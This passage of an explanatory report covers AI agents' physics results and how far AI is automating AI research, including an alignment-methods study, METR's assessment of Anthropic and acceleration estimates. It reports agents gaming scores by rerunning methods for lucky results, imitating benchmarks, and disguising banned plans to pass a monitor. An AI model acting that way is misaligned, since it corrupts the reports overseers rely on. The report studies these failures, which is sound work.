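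b = −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ²

Here λ is the strength of the interaction between gluons, adjusted for the number of kinds of gluon. Since λ² is positive, b is negative, and the transition is abrupt at weak coupling as well as at strong coupling. It would be natural for the transition to be abrupt at every strength in between, but this calculation doesn't prove that.

According to EconoTimes, the preprint says that a physicist checked several known cases and that a second Claude calculation using a different method gave the same result. The 2005 result for gluons would be an obvious case to check. Two faulty calculations are unlikely to agree on a number like 1.48 by chance, but they could share a mistake that changes the sign and therefore the conclusion. There is also much less to compare here than in the nine-loop problem.

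The preprint credits an internal Claude research model without naming a version, while Anthropic credits Fable 5.2. Both can be right if the internal model was an early version of Fable 5.2, like the one in the thousand-agent repeat. Other physicists can test the claim about Claude's ability more easily if the released model can do the same calculation.

### Limits that follow from a symmetry

The other result comes from the modular bootstrap, and Elia summarises it as a mathematical limit on quantum gravity. This method uses consistency to narrow down which theories are possible, whereas the amplitude bootstrap uses it to narrow down one answer within a theory.

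Physicists apply it to conformal field theories, which look the same at every scale. The simplest have one dimension of space and one of time, and some of them are equivalent to theories of gravity with one extra dimension of space. Each theory has a number c, the central charge, which roughly counts how many independent things can vibrate in it. Each state in the theory has a number Δ that measures its energy, starting from 0 for empty space. When c is large, states with Δ above about c/12 can be black holes in the equivalent theory of gravity.

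The partition function adds up a contribution from every state:

Z(β) = Σ e^(−β(Δ − c/12))

The sign Σ means a sum over all the states, and β is the inverse of the temperature. Mathematically, the theory lives on the surface of a doughnut. One way around the doughnut is space, with length 2π, and the other way has length β. The theory has no preference about which direction is space, so swapping them must leave Z unchanged. After rescaling so that space has length 2π again, this gives the modular symmetry:

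Z(β) = Z(4π²/β)

At β = 2π, both sides have the same temperature, and the symmetry forces the slope of Z to be zero there. If x stands for 2π(Δ − c/12), this means that

Σ x e^(−x) = 0

For empty space, x is −πc/6, so its term is negative. Some other state must have a positive x to balance it, which means that state's Δ is above c/12. So the symmetry alone implies that the theory has states in the range where black holes lie.

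With one more equation, physicists can limit how high the first state above empty space can be. The symmetry also restricts the third derivative of Z at the same point. Call the value of x for empty space x₀. Combining the two equations so that the term for empty space cancels leaves a sum over all the other states:

Σ x (x − x₀)(x + x₀ − 3) e^(−x) = 0

If every one of these states had x greater than 3 − x₀, every term would be positive and the sum could not be zero. So at least one state must have x no greater than 3 − x₀. In terms of Δ₁, the energy of the lowest state above empty space, this says

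Δ₁ ≤ c/6 + 3/(2π) ≈ c/6 + 0.48

Simeon Hellerman published a slightly stronger version of this limit in 2009. It means that a theory of gravity of this type can't contain only empty space and extremely heavy black holes, because there has to be something at or below the limit. By 2019, other physicists had used many more equations to lower the limit numerically to about c/9.1 when c is large, which is still above c/12.

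Improving a limit like this requires a better combination of equations, and finding one may take a long search or a clever idea. Checking it is much easier, as the last few steps show. If Claude found its limit this way, physicists can check the argument without knowing how Claude arrived at it. In that respect, the argument is more like a Lean proof than a long calculation is, even if people do the checking.

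### Longer work or better ideas?

The nine-loop result is mainly evidence of longer work. In some ways it is better evidence than the Fermat run of how long a single agent can keep working. The Fermat agents worked on small pieces that were checked separately. On the nine-loop problem, probably only a few agents followed one procedure for days, and an early mistake could have made every later step wrong. They had no kernel to reject each bad step, but they could check for errors by looking for equations with no solution and comparing the two routes.

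Schwartz's project is a useful comparison because it was about the same size. It used 36 million tokens, which is within the range that the nine-loop budget could have bought. Claude Opus 4.5 needed an expert to correct it throughout, while Fable 5.1, released some months later, apparently needed only a one-sentence prompt. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but Schwartz's problem also required Claude to derive a new formula from first principles, whereas the nine-loop method was already in several papers. A fairer test would be to give a current model a single prompt for a problem like Schwartz's with no published solution.

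The evidence for better ideas is weaker. The clearest example is the jamming proof, where Claude saw something that two experts had missed for ten years. Claude did this in a conversation rather than a run of several days, and the experts supplied the conjecture and corrected the argument. In the Hawking–Page problem, physicists had known since 2003 which number they needed and, in principle, how to get it. A new limit in the modular bootstrap could reflect a new idea, a long search or both.

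People also chose the problems, or had at least written them down. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a later attempt to let Claude look for problems that suited it. Schwartz built BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations of a kind that turn up in many sciences, and Claude used it to find connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, the connections were often "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable", so Schwartz brought in experts from those fields to steer the work toward questions they cared about.

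Zamponi is enthusiastic about generative AI and compares it with the industrial revolution, but he worries that it also encourages poor research, which is already straining peer review.

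## What does the run say about AI automating AI research?

AI companies already use agents in their own research, and the Fermat run looks like a reason to expect much more of this. The argument goes:

- Agents did years of expert work in eleven days.
- Much of AI research can be split into pieces that a program can score, like the proof.
- So agents can take over much of AI research.

The claim about the agents' work is true, though people supplied the route and replaced a failed harness. The claim about AI research is only partly true. Even if agents took over most of the work, the rest would limit the pace. For example, if they did 80% of a researcher's job instantly and the researcher still did the other 20%, research would go at most five times faster.

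### Which parts look like a proof?

| Part of AI research | Closest match in the Fermat run | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Peng's choice of the theorem | No program can score a question before somebody has worked on it |
| Designing experiments | Splitting a theorem into cards | Lean checks that the pieces imply the whole, but nothing checks that an experiment tests the right idea |
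| Writing and running code | Writing proofs | Tests miss some faults, and a large training run is expensive to repeat |
| Judging results | Lean's verdict | Scores are noisy and can rise for the wrong reason |

Of the tasks in AI research, writing and running code is the most like formalizing a proof. Designing experiments can also be similar if people have already agreed on how to score them, because agents can then try many designs and keep the best. The agents' work on Fermat included nothing like choosing the research question or deciding whether the score measures anything important.

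### Research with a score

A software speedup is nearly as easy to check as a proof. Claude optimized more than 30 biomolecular models, which make predictions about molecules such as proteins, in under four weeks, and made them about four times faster on average. Anyone can time a model before and after a change and compare its outputs with the original's. The models are also separate jobs, so getting stuck on one doesn't have to delay the others. But this work doesn't involve deciding what a model should predict or finding a better way to predict it.

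Inventing a training method is closer to what AI researchers do. Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave this job to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The field was alignment, which is about making AI systems behave as people intend. Five agents at a time worked on one kind of bad behaviour in a small open model, repeating these steps for up to 48 hours:

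1. Read a shared survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. Choose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Write the code and submit it to a monitor, another copy of Claude that rejects banned shortcuts.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Have a separate evaluator score the model, and post the result for the other agents.

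Like the Fermat agents, these had a shared record, short pieces of work and cheap retries. The evaluator measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved on each benchmark:

share of gap closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

It then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which a poor result on one benchmark lowers more than it would an ordinary average. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would average 63% but have a geometric mean of 43%. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

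| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape the answer | 60% |
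| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. So the agents had done more than learn to pass particular tests.

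### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, the study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the study's team implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

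The agents could see a score and try again and the people could not, so Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. Anthropic is less careful in its summary, which reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%. The paper's chart compares the agents' best ideas with the average human idea, which probably explains these figures. The best human idea for deception closed more than half of the gap.

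The researchers' ideas didn't help the agents much either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This fits the thousand-agent repeat, which finished without comments from a researcher. But in both cases people had already decided what would count as success.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated alignment researchers*, got a similarly strong result on a single score. Nine agents tried to train a model to perform as well as one trained on the correct answers, which would earn a score of 1.0. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

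### Retrying against a noisy score

Lean rejects a broken proof every time it is submitted, but retraining a model with the same method gives a slightly different score each time, so an agent can move up the leaderboard by luck. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, the highest score will be about 8 points above the true value.

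Some agents took advantage of this. The study's monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and some disguised a banned plan to get it approved. None of these attempts became a reported result. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

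Retries also add more delay when each experiment takes longer. Five agents sharing 150 training runs of 30 minutes each can finish in 15 hours. If each run took a week, the same search would last about seven months. According to the study, some failures may appear only when a model has worked as an agent for days, so the study's fast loop may not extend to them.

One trial was closer to an AI company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of test used for the final score.

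Without a reliable way to score results, automated research can mislead people even if the agents are trying to help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that such research could convince researchers that a dangerous AI is safe. Agents that share a model are likely to share mistakes, as in the Fermat run, but this kind of research has no proof-checking kernel to catch them.

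*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact that show how hard it is for people to check the agents' work. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, written in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly to raise a score, and in other cases misunderstood what the score was meant to measure.

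### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

The most direct evidence about everyday research comes from OpenAI's records of tasks its staff gave to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that these were delegated tasks, so the 46% excludes work that researchers kept for themselves, perhaps because they expected an agent to fail. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, so the rise since March may understate the progress.

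The agents' success depends heavily on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both tasks have measurable results, so measurability alone isn't enough for agents to succeed. Inference code has to be fast and correct and also fit into a large existing system, which makes it more like the changes that software maintainers judge than like a separate Lean proof.

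At a 46% success rate, an agent would complete five such tasks in a row without help only about 2% of the time. It can do much better if a person checks each step and asks for another attempt, but then the project still needs that person. METR's time horizon estimates passed 16 hours in the spring, so the agents seem to manage much longer tasks in METR's self-contained tests than in OpenAI's everyday work.

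OpenAI's staff still find the agents worth using heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. At the higher rate, one researcher would take about 13 days to use $300,000 of AI, which is The Next Web's estimate of what the August run cost.

### Can models tell which research is worth doing?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test keeps 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least 2 points. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

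Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Guessing gives 50% on average, and with only 92 pairs a guesser would often score between 40% and 60%. All the other models scored within that range, including some of the best at long agentic tasks. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models have apparently not improved at this kind of judgement as they have got better at other work.

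Part of the trouble is that the models focused on how well each proposal answered the question Opus 4.6 had been given, though the instructions told both people and models not to. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so future models may be able to close much of the gap.

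People aren't very reliable judges here either. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the higher figure comes from keeping only the clearest cases. The test also doesn't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research, because nobody carried them out. Both problems make it hard to train a model for good judgement the way companies can train one to write proofs.

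### METR's look inside Anthropic

While these studies all look at pieces of research, METR tried to measure whether AI is speeding up an entire company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

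METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4.

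*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If we apply that share to the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old pace.

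Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement, especially on how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

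Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling a company's pace takes far more than doubling the speed of its researchers, because models also improve when companies use more computing power in training. Suppose computing power and researchers' better methods each used to supply one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units without faster growth in computing power, the methods would have to supply three units, triple what they did before.

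Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Here is the same calculation for four of METR's estimates:

| Overall pace compared with before | Progress in methods | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
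| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Cotra settles on a speed-up of about tenfold, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report. But the table shows that the estimate depends heavily on the starting figure. Within METR's range, AI might be making researchers anywhere from slightly more productive to more than twenty times as productive.

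Extra code alone would not get them to ten. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, which it calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what this would mean if each line were as good as before and coding had taken half of a researcher's time:

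gain in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

To reach ten this way, researchers would need 100 times as much code. So if the overall pace has really doubled, AI must be helping a great deal with other parts of the work, such as designing and interpreting experiments. That would be surprising given the results on TASTE, though agents could speed up analysis without being good at choosing projects. If the overall pace is only 1.4 times the old one, the extra code could supply roughly the labor needed.

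Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, because faster researchers would build models that speed them up further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. However, AECI consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and the same progress may be less useful for open-ended work like the staff tasks that Hong describes.

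### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the reason.

Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its research changed quickly. In its public risk report in August, the company said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that it had passed 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)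 agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough. But Anthropic's announcement therefore does not confirm METR's estimate, which covers the past year. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold on observed progress.

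### What the Fermat run adds

The agents in the Fermat run had to keep about 30,000 statements consistent with one another for eleven days, and every piece of the final argument had to be right. The alignment experiments don't show that agents can do this, because each method could succeed or fail without affecting the others, and the team needed only one good one. AI companies have similar engineering projects, such as moving a large training system to new hardware, where thousands of changes must work together and tests can catch many of the faults. The run is a good reason to expect agents to take on more of these projects.

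Outsiders can also check the proof, whereas METR's most informative evidence about AI research is secret. But the proof doesn't show how much of an AI company's work is similar to proving the theorem, which largely determines how much the company's pace would change.

The Fermat agents also knew that their goal was achievable. A researcher with a new training method usually doesn't know whether it can work. After thirty failed experiments, the researcher has to decide whether to keep trying or give up on the idea. The Fermat agents never had to make that decision about their main goal.
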